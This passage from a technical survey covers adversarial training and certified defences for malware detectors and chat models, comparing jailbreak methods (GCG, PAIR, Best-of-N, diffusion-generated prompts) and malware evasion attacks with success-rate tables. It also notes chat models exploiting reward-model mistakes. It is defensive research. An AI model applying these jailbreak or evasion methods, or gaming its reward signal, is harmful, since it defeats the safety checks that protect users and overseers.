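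More protection carried over when the search used in training ran for more passes. Training with a single displacement pass cut the success rate of in-place replacement by 26% and that of the Kreuk attack by 6%. These reductions are relative, as in-place replacement originally succeeded only 26% of the time. With 10 passes, both rates fell by at least another 20%. Lucas and colleagues suggest that a single pass mainly moves code around, which resembles in-place replacement, while later passes refine the inserted bytes to be as evasive as possible, as the Kreuk attack does with the bytes it appends. On this account, protection carries over between two attacks to the extent that they exploit the same weakness in the detector, even if they alter different parts of the file.

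Other detectors were trained without any search. One was trained on programs with random displacements, the same kind of change the attack makes but not guided by a gradient. The displacement attack still succeeded against it 78% of the time, compared with 13% after training on guided displacements for the same number of passes. Training on randomly appended bytes lowered the Kreuk attack's success rate only from 84% to 79%, and training on random replacements gave no protection against in-place replacement. The allowed changes were the same in each comparison, so the difference comes from the search.

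Lucas and colleagues did not see the collapse that Li, Akil and Bertino found when the attacker's limit grew. Detectors trained on displacements that enlarged the file by at most 1% withstood displacements of 3% and 5% about as well as detectors trained on all three sizes. For the Kreuk attack, training with the small limit worked better than adding the largest one, which left the detector catching 17% of unaltered malware instead of 96% at a threshold that flags one benign file in a thousand. The two papers differ in their detectors, their attacks and what a larger limit means. Allowing more appended code gives the attacker more places to put the same kind of bytes, while a larger pixel limit permits changes that no training example contained.

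Lucas and colleagues also tried to get broad protection by training on examples that need not be working programs. Their Greedy method finds the bytes that matter most to the detector's decision and overwrites them with the most evasive values. It gave some protection against all three attacks and needed far less computation. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, which builds on that work, describes the method as promising but "far less effective".

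The researchers repeated each attack five times to reduce noise, but they tested only 100 malicious programs, all under 512 KB. Each percentage point is one program, so a fall from 90% to 5% is clear, but a 6% relative reduction is hard to distinguish from no effect. The three attacks also work only on unpacked 32-bit Windows programs that a disassembler can read, so the partial transfer is between closely related attacks. The experiment did not include the equivalent of switching from suffixes to rewritten requests in attacks on language models, such as writing the same malware again from its source code.

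## Training on more kinds of attack, more data and larger models

Training on one kind of attack mostly protects against that kind, so some defenders have trained on several kinds together. Others have generated training inputs that no existing attack would produce, or used larger models. Training on more kinds of attack also makes testing harder, because measuring protection against other attacks requires attacks that weren't used in training.

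### Shifting the embeddings of rewritten requests

PAP-AT, which trains on persuasive rewritings, protects against rewritings and lets suffixes through. CAT, which trains on shifted embeddings, does the opposite. The main method in *MIXAT*, also named MixAT, combines the two. A language model rewrites the harmful request, and the search then looks for the small shift of the rewritten text's embeddings that makes the harmful reply most likely. The allowed set is

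$$S_{\text{mix}}(x)=\{E(x')+\delta \mid x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon\}$$

where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rewritings of the request $x$ and $E$ turns text into embeddings. By default, half of the training batches contain shifted rewritings and the other half contain shifted plain requests. The search covers only the shifts. The rewritings are random, as in PAP-AT, so MixAT minimizes the average loss over rewritings and the worst loss over shifts.

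A simpler combination, DUALAT, trains on shifted plain requests and on unshifted rewritings. Suppose a single number could describe a prompt, with the plain request at 0, a rewriting at 5 and shifts of up to 1 in either direction. DUALAT would train on the range from −1 to 1 and the single point 5, while MixAT would train on the ranges from −1 to 1 and from 4 to 6.

The table gives the at-least-one success rate, over the same 40 requests and seven tests as before.

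| Model | None | CAT | PAP-AT | DUALAT | MixAT | MixAT with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100% | 70.0% | 77.5% | 22.5% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.0% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85.0% | not tested | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | not tested | 7.5% | not tested |

MixAT and DUALAT differ by only three requests on Zephyr, but the gap also appears when the share of rewritten requests in training changes. MixAT had the lower attack success rate at eight of the nine shares tested. The difference is clearest when every training request is rewritten. In that case, at least one attack succeeds on 77.5% of requests without shifts and on 12.5% with them. The shifts cut GCG's success rate from 55.0% to 2.5%, although neither version was trained on suffixes.

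Of the attacks in the test, MixAT trains only on persuasive rewritings (PAP) and plain requests. On Zephyr, the other rewriting attacks, TAP and PAIR, never succeed against it, and neither does AutoDAN. Prompts that people wrote and shared succeed 5.0% of the time, and GCG 12.5%. The protection therefore extends beyond the training attacks, and furthest to attacks that also rewrite the request in fluent text. GCG succeeds 5.0% of the time against the released version of CAT and 12.5% against the version the researchers retrained. MixAT does no better than CAT here, so the protection against suffixes evidently comes from the shifts.

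Adding GCG suffixes to the training examples took about eight times the computation and lowered GCG's success rate to 2.5% on all three models where the researchers tried it. But those models had then been trained on GCG, so the 7.5% for Zephyr is less informative about unfamiliar attacks than the 15.0%.

MixAT's rates are more stable than CAT's. Three rounds of attacks on the same Zephyr model gave rates of 12.5%, 17.5% and 15.0%. On 240 requests, without GCG, the rate was 6.7%. But the standard set-up stores each weight in only 4 bits to save memory. When the researchers trained and tested at full precision, the rate rose from 15.0% to 22.5% for MixAT and from 67.5% to 90.0% for CAT. On Llama 3, they also found that an attacker who repeats a request several times, with some randomness in the output, is more likely to get at least one harmful reply.

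### Mixtures for models that score text

Part of the uncertainty about chat models comes from the judge that decides whether a reply is harmful. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) avoids this problem by studying models that return a score. In a search engine, retrievers score the whole collection of passages, and rerankers then score a short list. Reward models score a chat model's replies, and developers use those scores to train it. Comparing scores shows whether an attack succeeded. An attack on a search model succeeds if an irrelevant passage scores highest, and an attack on a reward model succeeds if a worse reply outscores a better one.

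They trained models on four kinds of altered input, separately and together: random edits to characters and words, token swaps chosen with HotFlip's gradient, shifts of the embeddings, and inserted text, which was either an unrelated sentence or, for search models, the user's own query. Each training example received a single alteration. The test attacks that edit text were far stronger, with up to 512 steps and 256 candidates per step. One of these attacks, which was not used in training, replaces words with alternatives proposed by a masked language model, which predicts a blanked-out word from its context.

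The table gives success rates without adversarial training and with the combined training. The numbers in brackets are the average number of steps, counting each failed attack as 512 steps.

| Attack | Retriever, none | Retriever, combined | Reranker, none | Reranker, combined | Reward model, none | Reward model, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 99.7% (63) | 93.5% (163) | 94.2% (122) | 80.8% (273) | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
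| HotFlip swaps | 100% (16) | 100% (24) | 97.9% (62) | 94.5% (151) | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Masked-model swaps | 100% (34) | 100% (44) | 93.8% (88) | 92.4% (116) | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |
| Inserted sentence | 31.2% | 10.4% | 21.1% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% |

The combined training did not include the masked-model swaps, and it barely changes their success rate. The attacker needs 1.3 times as many steps against the search models and 1.7 times as many against the reward model. For the random edits, which were part of the training, the attacker needs 2.2 to 2.8 times as many. The training therefore gives some protection against an attack that was left out, but only about enough to slow it down, and the swaps are similar to two of the attacks that the models trained on.

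Protection carries over less between edits and insertions. Training the reranker only on inserted text cut the success rate of an inserted sentence from 21.1% to 0.2%, but random edits then succeeded slightly more often than before (96.2%). The reward model was an exception: training it on insertions raised the number of random edits an attacker needed from 98 to 163. Combined training can also protect less against an attack than training on that attack alone. HotFlip succeeded against the reranker 88.3% of the time after training on HotFlip alone and 94.5% after the combined training.

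The combined training barely affected average quality on ordinary tasks, which rose slightly for both search models (from 57.0 to 57.7 and from 61.5 to 62.4) and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for the reward model. Making chat models robust does much more harm to their ordinary performance, because they refuse more harmless requests. A likely reason for the difference is that a scoring model has no equivalent of refusing everything, since lowering every text's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged.

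A chat model trained on a reward model's scores also acts as an adversary, because it learns to write whatever scores highly, including answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Nobody designed this adversary as an attack, and it was not in the mixture. Tamber and colleagues trained one chat model on the ordinary reward model and another on the adversarially trained one, then had a third model compare their answers. It preferred the second chat model's answers in 46.3% of comparisons and the first's in 42.6%, with the rest tied. Under a stronger penalty for drifting from the original chat model, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The differences are small but statistically significant.

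### Eleven attacks on a malware detector

The same idea for malware is to run several attacks on each file and train on the most damaging result. If all the attacks stay within the allowed set, the loss found this way is at least as close to the worst case as any single attack's. How much closer depends on whether the attacks fail on the same files. Deqiang Li and Qianmu Li trained malware detectors this way in 2020, using several attack algorithms and kinds of file manipulation. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, interprets their results as showing that a greater variety of attacks did not make the detectors robust to a broader range of future malware. He objects that picking the strongest attack is not the same as covering more kinds of malware. He similarly criticizes EXE-scanner, a detector trained only on altered files and used alongside an existing one. It raised detection from 91% to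 over 97%, but its developers tested it with the attacks they had trained it on.

Rullo studies new malware families, for which defenders have only a few files. He uses MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. For each of 57 families of Windows malware, he trained MalConv on five files from that family and on all the other families, then tested it on the family's ten newest files. It missed 60 of the 570 test files, and these came from 23 of the families.

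He then altered the five known files of each family with 11 attacks. Some change bytes that Windows ignores, such as unused parts of the file header, and others insert material from benign programs. The attacks produced 4,336 evasive files from 285 originals, but one attack produced 2,443 of the evasive files, and two produced fewer than ten each. No attack succeeded on every family.

The size of a batch of altered files had little to do with how much it helped. Before retraining, MalConv caught only one of ten new files from the Vflooder family. It caught all ten after retraining on five files altered by one attack, but only four after retraining on 49 files altered by another. It also caught four after retraining on the pooled files from the attacks that had helped little. The 49 files sit close together in plots of MalConv's internal representations, so it learned roughly the same thing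 from each.

This led Rullo to drop the attacks. His own method, Phantomware, never produces an altered program. It takes the 128 numbers with which MalConv represents a benign file just before its final decision, and moves them towards malware:

$$\tilde{m}=g+\alpha\,\Delta$$

Here $g$ is the representation of a benign file and $\Delta$ is the difference between the average malicious and average benign representations, with more weight on the coordinates that separate the two classes well. The step size $\alpha$ is random, between 0.1 and 1. Phantomware uses the benign files closest to the malware family and those at the outer edges of the benign data. It labels 50 points made this way as malicious and retrains only MalConv's last layer. It has no inner search, and the points don't correspond to any program.

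Phantomware reduced the missed files from 60 to 12. Retraining on the output of all 11 attacks did about as well in 18 of the 23 families and worse in five. Running the attacks took 655 minutes per family, and Phantomware took about six. The results are good evidence that Phantomware saves computation. They are weaker evidence for Rullo's larger claim that training on attacks teaches a detector only those attacks' patterns, because the attack-trained detector caught most of the test files, which were unaltered new malware that none of the 11 attacks had produced.

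Both methods also make the detector flag more benign files. MalConv's false positive rate was below 1%. With Phantomware it rose to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family, and after training on the attacks it exceeded 10% for three families. The detector may therefore catch some of the extra malware only because it flags more files overall.

Rullo tested the Phantomware version on altered files, and it caught 1,886 of 1,961 (96%). But the attacks had optimized these files against the original MalConv. A fresh search against the new detector would probably evade it more often, as fresh searches did against Gemini 2.5. Files that only just crossed the old detector's boundary are also easy to catch once the boundary moves. Rullo ran this test only on the Phantomware version, so we don't know whether the 11-attack version would have done worse.

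### Sampling prompts from a diffusion model

Hu and colleagues make an argument about chat models much like Rullo's. Adversarially trained models still comply with harmful requests rewritten in the past tense or translated into another language. These prompts are ordinary text that the training data happened not to include, rather than the output of an optimizer. They say the formula has two sources of error. The search may miss the worst shift of a prompt, and the training prompts may be a poor sample of all the prompts people could write. Work on adversarial training has concentrated on the first.

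Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), enlarges the sample with a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can continue a prompt but can't easily work out which prompt would have led to a given reply. A diffusion language model fills in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given a harmful reply and a blank where the prompt should be, it writes prompts that fit. For each harmful behaviour in the training data, DAT generates 1,000 prompts, tries them on the model that it will train, and keeps the 16 that draw the most harmful answers, which makes 1,600 prompts in total. It then shifts their embeddings as CAT does:

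$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid\hat{y})}\Big[\max_{\delta}L_{\text{adv}}(\theta,x+\delta,\hat{y},y)\Big]+\lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid\hat{y})$ is the diffusion model's distribution of prompts for the harmful reply $\hat{y}$, $y$ is a refusal, and the last term keeps the model's behaviour on harmless prompts close to what it was. Like MixAT's, the objective averages over prompts and maximises over shifts. The methods differ mainly in where the prompts come from, though DAT also sets no practical limit on the size of the shifts.

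Hu and colleagues prove that the expected robust loss on the diffusion model's prompts differs from the loss on real prompts by at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the largest possible size of the loss and $\varepsilon$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the diffusion model's prompts are from real ones. Two losses between $-M$ and $M$ cannot differ by more than $2M$ anyway, so the theorem is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small, and Hu and colleagues don't measure it. The loss they train on also has no upper or lower limit unless they clip it, which they mention as an option. The theorem therefore helps explain the idea but gives no guarantee for the trained models.

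The tests covered 100 harmful behaviours. Best-of-N tries 1,000 versions of a prompt with scrambled words, random capitals and altered characters. Repeated sampling sends the unaltered request 1,000 times. The diffusion attack uses prompts from a diffusion model. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated sampling | Diffusion prompts | At least one |
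|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts, no shifts | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

When MixAT's developers tested MixAT with GCG on this model, at least one attack succeeded on 15% of requests. Here the figure is 77%, and the diffusion prompts alone are enough to reach it. The two tests also used different harmful requests, judges and attack budgets, but the other four attacks rarely succeed against MixAT here either. MixAT's apparent robustness to many kinds of attack depended on which attacks the test included. Anyone can send the diffusion prompts as text, so this is a real weakness, unlike the vulnerability of some malware detectors to altered images that don't correspond to any program.

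DAT's result has the same limitation, because the diffusion attack uses the technique that generates DAT's training prompts. Without that attack, DAT has no advantage. Adding up the success rates of the other four attacks shows that together they break at most 10% of requests against MixAT with GCG and at most 18% against DAT. On Qwen2.5 14B these limits are 7% and 8%, while the diffusion prompts succeed 75% of the time against MixAT with GCG and 14% against DAT. DAT clearly adds protection against one more kind of attack and keeps most of the protection that the embedding shifts give. It is still unclear whether DAT covers the wider range of natural requests. None of the five attacks puts a request into the past tense or translates it, although failures on such requests were the reason for the method.

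Hu and colleagues think MixAT failed because it relies on attacks tailored to one model, such as GCG. But GCG suffixes make up only 10% of that version's training examples. Another 45% are persuasive rewritings in ordinary language, and the rest are plain requests. A simpler explanation is that the persuasive rewritings, which use 40 strategies, are unlike the texts a diffusion model writes.

Training on 16 diffusion prompts per behaviour instead of one lowered the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. The quality of the prompts mattered even more. The attack succeeded on 22% of behaviours after training on the 16 prompts out of 1,000 that best drew out a harmful reply, compared with 61% for the 16 worst and 54% for a single good one. Choosing the best 16 is a crude search for high-loss inputs, run once against the undefended model, so DAT still searches for damaging prompts but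 does part of the search before training.

Phantomware drops that search, and it needed less data, since 500 synthetic points worked no better than 50. Dropping the search may leave a gap. In the row for diffusion prompts without shifts, training on varied prompts alone protected well against similar prompts, but Best-of-N still succeeded 88% of the time. Rullo reports no experiment in which an attacker searches against the finished detector, so Phantomware could have the same weakness. DAT also makes models refuse more harmless prompts, as CAT does. Llama 3 trained with either method answers 46.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 66.0% for the undefended model.

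### Larger models

Larger models did not consistently help the methods tested in *MIXAT*. Between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the at-least-one rate fell for CAT and MixAT but rose for PAP-AT. Two sizes are too few to show a trend. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters in the Pythia family, and from 0.5 to 14 billion in the Qwen2.5 family.

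Most of their tasks are yes/no classifications, such as whether an email is spam or a film review is positive. They used three attacks, which all add tokens to the end of the text. One adds random tokens, another is GCG, and the third is BEAST, a search that builds a suffix one token at a time without gradients. They counted only examples that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that a small model's ordinary mistakes would not look like a lack of robustness.

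Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, GCG's success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to under 20% against the largest. On spam, a more than fiftyfold increase in size made the attack more successful, and on a task of comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. The attacks became steadily more successful against both defended and undefended models as Howe and colleagues gave them more computation.

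*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) describes a similar pattern in chat models that had only their developers' usual training. It reports that breaking the larger Qwen2.5 models took up to 20 times as much computation with GCG, but only 2.8 times as much with JailBroken, another jailbreak method. Success rates were similar at every size. The largest model tested has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so some of the extra computation with GCG may come only from running a bigger network.

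With adversarial training, model size does seem to help. Howe and colleagues trained in rounds of 1,000 attacked examples, and larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given robustness. They still needed more computation overall, because each example takes more computation in a larger network. Howe and colleagues also report that larger models often, though not always, transferred their defence to a new threat model better than smaller ones did. This is the most direct evidence that size widens protection, but it is weak evidence of how models would handle rewritten requests, because all three attacks append tokens.

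They also asked who gains when both sides spend more. For each model size, they plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation the defender has spent on adversarial training, both on logarithmic scales. A straight line with slope $s$ on such a plot means

$$A\propto D^{s}$$

where $A$ is the attacker's computation and $D$ the defender's. If $s$ were 0.5 (an invented figure), a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. If both then quadrupled their spending, the attacker would have twice what he needed and would succeed more often. Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 at every size, so the attacker gains when both sides scale up equally.

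More hopefully, they found that the lines for larger models lie further up and to the left, which favours the defender. If this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could take more computation than defending it, but this extrapolates beyond the models they trained. For a model of fixed size, more adversarial training doesn't close the gap, because the slope stays below 1.

These experiments are closer to malware detection than most work on chat models, because the classifier gives a yes/no verdict, the attacker may only add to the input, and the addition doesn't change the correct label. Two of the tasks guarantee this last condition by design, and Howe and colleagues checked samples by hand in the others. The smallest Pythia model, with 7.6 million parameters, is about the size of the detector that Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained in 2018. They trained only one size of network,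 so their results can't show whether a larger one would have resisted attacks it had not trained on. The spam and film-review results make it plausible that a larger detector would have needed fewer altered files. But every Pythia model had already trained on about 300 billion tokens of text before adversarial training. The malware detector trained only on a few tens of thousands of rows of bits, and a larger network might not have learned any more from them.

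## Models whose worst case is known without a search

Adversarial training protects against the worst input its search finds, but a better search may find a worse one. If attackers can only add features to malware, a designer can avoid this problem with a monotone detector, whose score for "malicious" never falls when a program gains a feature.

Let $f(x)$ be the score of a file with row $x$, and write $x\le\bar{x}$ if $\bar{x}$ has every feature that $x$ has. The proof that no addition helps the attacker takes three lines:

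1. Every allowed version $\bar{x}$ in $S(x)$ has all the features of $x$, so $x\le\bar{x}$.
2. The score never falls when features are added, so $f(x)\le f(\bar{x})$.
3. The unaltered file $x$ also belongs to $S(x)$, so the lowest score in the set is $f(x)$.

The worst version of the file is therefore the file itself:

$$\max_{\bar{x}\in S(x)}L(\theta,\bar{x},1)=L(\theta,x,1)$$

Training needs no inner search, and the evasion rate on unaltered malware is also the evasion rate against every possible set of additions.

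The usual way to make a network monotone is to forbid negative weights. If every weight is zero or positive and no unit's output falls as its input rises, then adding a feature cannot lower the values in any layer, including the final score. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, enforce this by setting any negative weights to zero after each training step.

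Suppose a detector computes $2a-1.5b-1$ and flags a file if the result is above zero. Here $a$ is 1 if the file makes a call that records keystrokes, $b$ is 1 if it makes a call that opens a print dialogue, and both are otherwise 0. The numbers are invented. A keylogger with only the first call scores 1, but it can evade detection by adding the second, which lowers its score to −0.5. A monotone detector prevents this because it can't use negative weights, so no added call can lower the score. The weight of $b$ becomes 0, and the keylogger scores 1 with or without the print dialogue. But a harmless word processor that makes both calls now also scores 1 and is flagged, although the original detector accepted it at −0.5.

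Fleshman and colleagues write that only the last layer needs non-negative weights and inputs, although in practice they constrained every layer. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested a network with non-negative weights only in its output layer, and a white-box attacker evaded it every time. Adding a feature could still lower the values that the earlier layers passed on.

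### What the guarantee costs

Two teams in the contest that Verwer and colleagues describe entered networks with non-negative weights. The larger network, NNNN, missed 5.4% of unaltered malware and exactly 5.4% under each of the organizers' three white-box attacks. The blind attack entry that did best against the other defences got only 2.0% of its files past NNNN, a lower rate than for unaltered malware. NNNN's F1 score on unmodified files was 0.883, compared with 0.905 for the network trained with GRAMS and 0.913 for the undefended network. NNNN and the GRAMS network tied for first place among the defences.

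If half of the test files were malware, these F1 scores imply that NNNN flagged about 20% of benign files and the other two networks about 11%, so part of NNNN's low evasion rate comes from flagging more files of every kind. NNWC, the other non-negative network, was about 200 times smaller. It missed 10.8% of malware under every white-box attack and, by the same calculation, flagged about 14% of benign files. Without an attack, it therefore missed more malware and flagged more benign files than the undefended network.

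Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Take any detector with score $s$, and define a new score for each file as the lowest value of $s$ over all the file's allowed versions:

$$m(x)=\min_{\bar{x}\in S(x)}s(\bar{x})$$

The new score is monotone because a file with more features has fewer allowed versions. On malware, its worst case is the same as the old detector's. On benign files it is never higher than $s$, so it raises no additional false alarms. A monotone detector could therefore replace any detector trained with the malware objective and do at least as well on that objective. The loss of accuracy comes from requiring robustness to every addition, so it would also occur with a perfect inner search. Real monotone networks may lose more accuracy than necessary because they are harder to train well.

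Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) prove in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that, whatever moves an attacker has, any detector that withstands them all can be rewritten as a re-encoding of the features followed by a monotone classifier. The proof builds the new features from the detector's own ranking of files, so it doesn't show how to find a good encoding.

*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) measured how much detection performance is lost by making a classifier monotonic. It used over a million Windows programs, with decision trees trained on older scans and tested on newer ones. The table compares its result with others. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random malicious file above a random benign one, so random guessing scores 50%.

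| Detector | Measure, without attack | Unconstrained | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incer and colleagues, trees | Malware caught at about 1% false alarms | 74.6% | 61.9% |
| Fleshman and colleagues, MalConv | Accuracy | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Gimenez and colleagues, network on 40 hand-picked features | AUC | 89.9% | 69.0% |
| Herzog and colleagues, standard Android network | F1 | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| Herzog and colleagues, their own design | F1 | 48.1% | 38.4% |

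The rows use different data and measures, so comparisons between them mean little. The drop for Incer and colleagues reflects both monotonicity and the removal of about half of the 200,000 features. In the experiment by Gimenez and colleagues, the unconstrained network on the 40 features also withstood all eight attacks they tried. The monotone network lost 21 points of AUC in exchange for a guarantee, and those attacks did not show that the guarantee was necessary.

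Incer and colleagues recovered most of the loss by running both kinds of detector and flagging a file if either one does. The combination caught 73% of malware at about 1% false alarms. An attacker limited to the moves Incer and colleagues allow can't hide the 56% that the monotone detector catches, but can hide the other 17%.

The most recent design, by Herzog and colleagues, is called MalSets. It reads an Android app as a set of text strings, such as permissions and web addresses. A network turns each string into a list of numbers, and the detector keeps only the largest value in each position of the list:

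$$f(S)=b+\sum_j w_j\max_{s\in S}\phi_j(s),\qquad w_j\ge 0$$

Here $S$ is the set of strings in the app and $\phi_j(s)$ is the $j$-th number for string $s$. Adding a string can raise a maximum but never lower it, so only the final weights $w_j$ have to be non-negative, and the network that computes $\phi$ can use weights of either sign. Taking the maximum instead of the sum raised F1 by only 2.1 points, so most of the improvement over the fully non-negative network must come from other parts of the design and training.

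Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets on apps from the 30 months after the initial training year, updating it with 400 newly labelled apps a month. Testing on later apps partly explains why all the F1 scores are low. Five attacks inserted up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps, and none got a detected app past MalSets. The white-box attack succeeded 96.5% of the time against the same design without the constraint.

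They also tested something close to adversarial training, in which the white-box attacker altered all the malware and the altered apps entered the monthly updates. This cut the evasion rate of the unconstrained design to 24.5%, and its F1 was 36.7%. If the attacker kept altering each app until it was also unlikely to be chosen for labelling, F1 fell to 30.3%. MalSets, the monotone detector, stayed at 38.4% throughout. Its F1 is therefore 1.7 to 8.1 points higher than the unconstrained design's if every malware author attacks, and about ten points lower if none does.

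### Where the guarantee ends

Microsoft notes in its explanation of monotone models that an attacker can lower the score by removing a feature. A malware author with the source code may be able to remove features. Herzog and colleagues leave removal out of their threat model and call robustness to it an open problem.

Adding something to a program can also remove something from the detector's input. Fleshman and colleagues applied non-negative weights to MalConv, which reads raw bytes, and attacked it by appending bytes to malicious files. The attack evaded the ordinary version 95.4% of the time and the constrained version 0.6% of the time, although theory predicted 0%. MalConv fills up short files with a padding value, and it had learned to treat padding as a weak sign of malware, probably because the malicious files in its training data were shorter on average. The appended bytes replaced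 some of the padding and so removed that sign. Random bytes worked as well as optimized ones.

The same problem was worse with EMBER, a standard set of features for Windows programs. Some of its features record what share of a file's bytes has each value. An attacker can lower that share by adding other bytes, and a monotone classifier guarantees nothing if its inputs can be lowered. Gimenez and colleagues found that a monotone network on EMBER features withstood attacks on 71.5% of the malware, compared with 82.0% for an unconstrained network.

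A designer can guard against some removals by choosing the features carefully. Incer and colleagues asked whether an attacker could easily turn each feature on, off, or both, and dropped those that an attacker could easily switch both ways. An attacker can strip a trusted company's digital signature but can't forge one, so they encoded the feature as "not signed by this company", and stripping the signature changes it from 0 to 1. A program can load a library in two ways, and an attacker can easily switch between them, so they merged the two into one feature.

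An attacker who replaces the program's only call turns the row 1,0,0 into 0,0,1. If the two calls do the same job, a single feature for "either call" stays at 1. Gimenez and colleagues built a network, ERDALT, that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It withstood attacks on 96.0% of the malware and had an AUC of 93.0%. Decision trees with ordinary adversarial training withstood attacks on roughly 95% and had a higher AUC, 97.6%. ERDALT loses its guarantee if an attacker uses a move that the examples did not include.

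### Erasing tokens from a prompt

Monotone detection also works on sequences. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* describes networks that read a log of a program's actions and output a malware probability that cannot fall as the log gets longer. An equivalent chat filter would keep a harmful prompt flagged whatever text the user added.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) shows how to partly achieve this with an ordinary filter, a model that labels prompts harmful or safe. Its erase-and-check procedure removes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a limit $d$, and runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the procedure flags the prompt.

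Suppose the filter flags a request $P$, and an attacker appends a suffix of at most $d$ tokens. One of the shortened versions is then exactly $P$, so the procedure flags the prompt whatever the suffix is. The share of harmful prompts the procedure catches under attack is therefore at least the share the filter catches with no attack, and this lower bound can be measured without running an attack. On AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG, this certified rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task.

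The guarantee requires extra computation and increases false alarms. With $d=20$, a suffix defence needs 21 filter runs. If the attacker may insert one block of tokens anywhere, the number grows with the length of the prompt, to roughly 1,000 for a 50-token prompt. If the attacker may scatter the tokens, the procedure must try every way of erasing up to 20 of the 50, about $10^{14}$ combinations. Kumar and colleagues also offer faster variants without a guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and still detects more than 90% of prompts with GCG suffixes.

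At $d=20$ in the suffix case, the procedure passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT, so it would block 20,000 to 30,000 of every million harmless prompts. Requests with alarming words, like those in XSTest, would probably be blocked more often. For example, "Tell me how to kill a linux process" becomes "Tell me how to kill" after a few erasures. Kumar and colleagues reduced such errors by adding shortened safe prompts, labelled as safe, to DistilBERT's training data.

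### Random deletion and interval bounds

Erase-and-check covers only additions. *RS-Del (2023)* describes a certificate for sequences that also covers deletions and substitutions, and tests it on malware. The certificate relies on randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over a classifier's predictions on many randomly altered copies of an input. RS-Del alters each copy by deleting elements at random.

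The case of insertions shows why this works. Suppose each byte is deleted independently with probability $p$, and a share $v$ of the copies of a file get the verdict "malicious". If an attacker inserts $r$ bytes, all of them disappear from a copy with probability $p^r$, and such copies look exactly like copies of the original file. The share of votes for "malicious" is therefore at least

$$p^r v$$

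If the votes on the original file are unanimous and a simple majority decides the label, withstanding 128 inserted bytes this way requires $p$ above about 99.4%. Each copy of a 10 KB file would then keep only about 60 bytes.

*RS-Del* reports certificates of up to 128 byte edits for MalConv without a significant loss of accuracy, though accuracy on unaltered files falls at higher levels of deletion. For a 10 KB file, such a certificate covers more than $10^{606}$ altered files. But 128 bytes is only about 1.3% of that file, and the MalGuise attack could enlarge a file by 5%. Gimenez and colleagues object to certifying malware detectors against small changes because an attacker has no reason to keep the changes small. *RS-Del* also improved robustness to published attacks well beyond the certified size, but it offers no guarantee against changes that large.

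For swapped words, researchers have used interval bounds. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions (2019)* assumes that the attacker may replace words with others from a fixed list. For each word, the method finds the lowest and highest value that each number in its embedding could take under any permitted swap. It passes these ranges through the network layer by layer and ends with a range that contains every loss the attacker could cause. Training then lowers the top of that range. An inner search gives a lower limit on the worst-case loss, while this method gives an upper one:

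$$\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\;\le\;U(\theta,x,y)$$

Here $U$ is the top of the range. If $U$ is low, no permitted combination of swaps fools the model.

The weakness is that $U$ can be far too high. Suppose two units in a layer always have the same value, between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method tracks each unit separately, so it allows for anything from −1 to 1. These errors accumulate with depth. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention (2022)* reports that the bounds became too loose to use on BERT, a language model far smaller than today's chat models. Its own method, which avoids interval bounds, certified 76.5% of film reviews and 90.6% of Yelp reviews. SAFER, an earlier method, gained some robustness, but its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82%.

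Interval methods are also hard to apply to chat models, because swapping one word can change the number of tokens and shift every token after it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP (2022)* says that these methods do not apply to models that read characters or pieces of words. That claim is too broad for character-based models, since *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation (2019)* used interval methods to certify a character-based classifier against character swaps.

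### From a filter to a chat model

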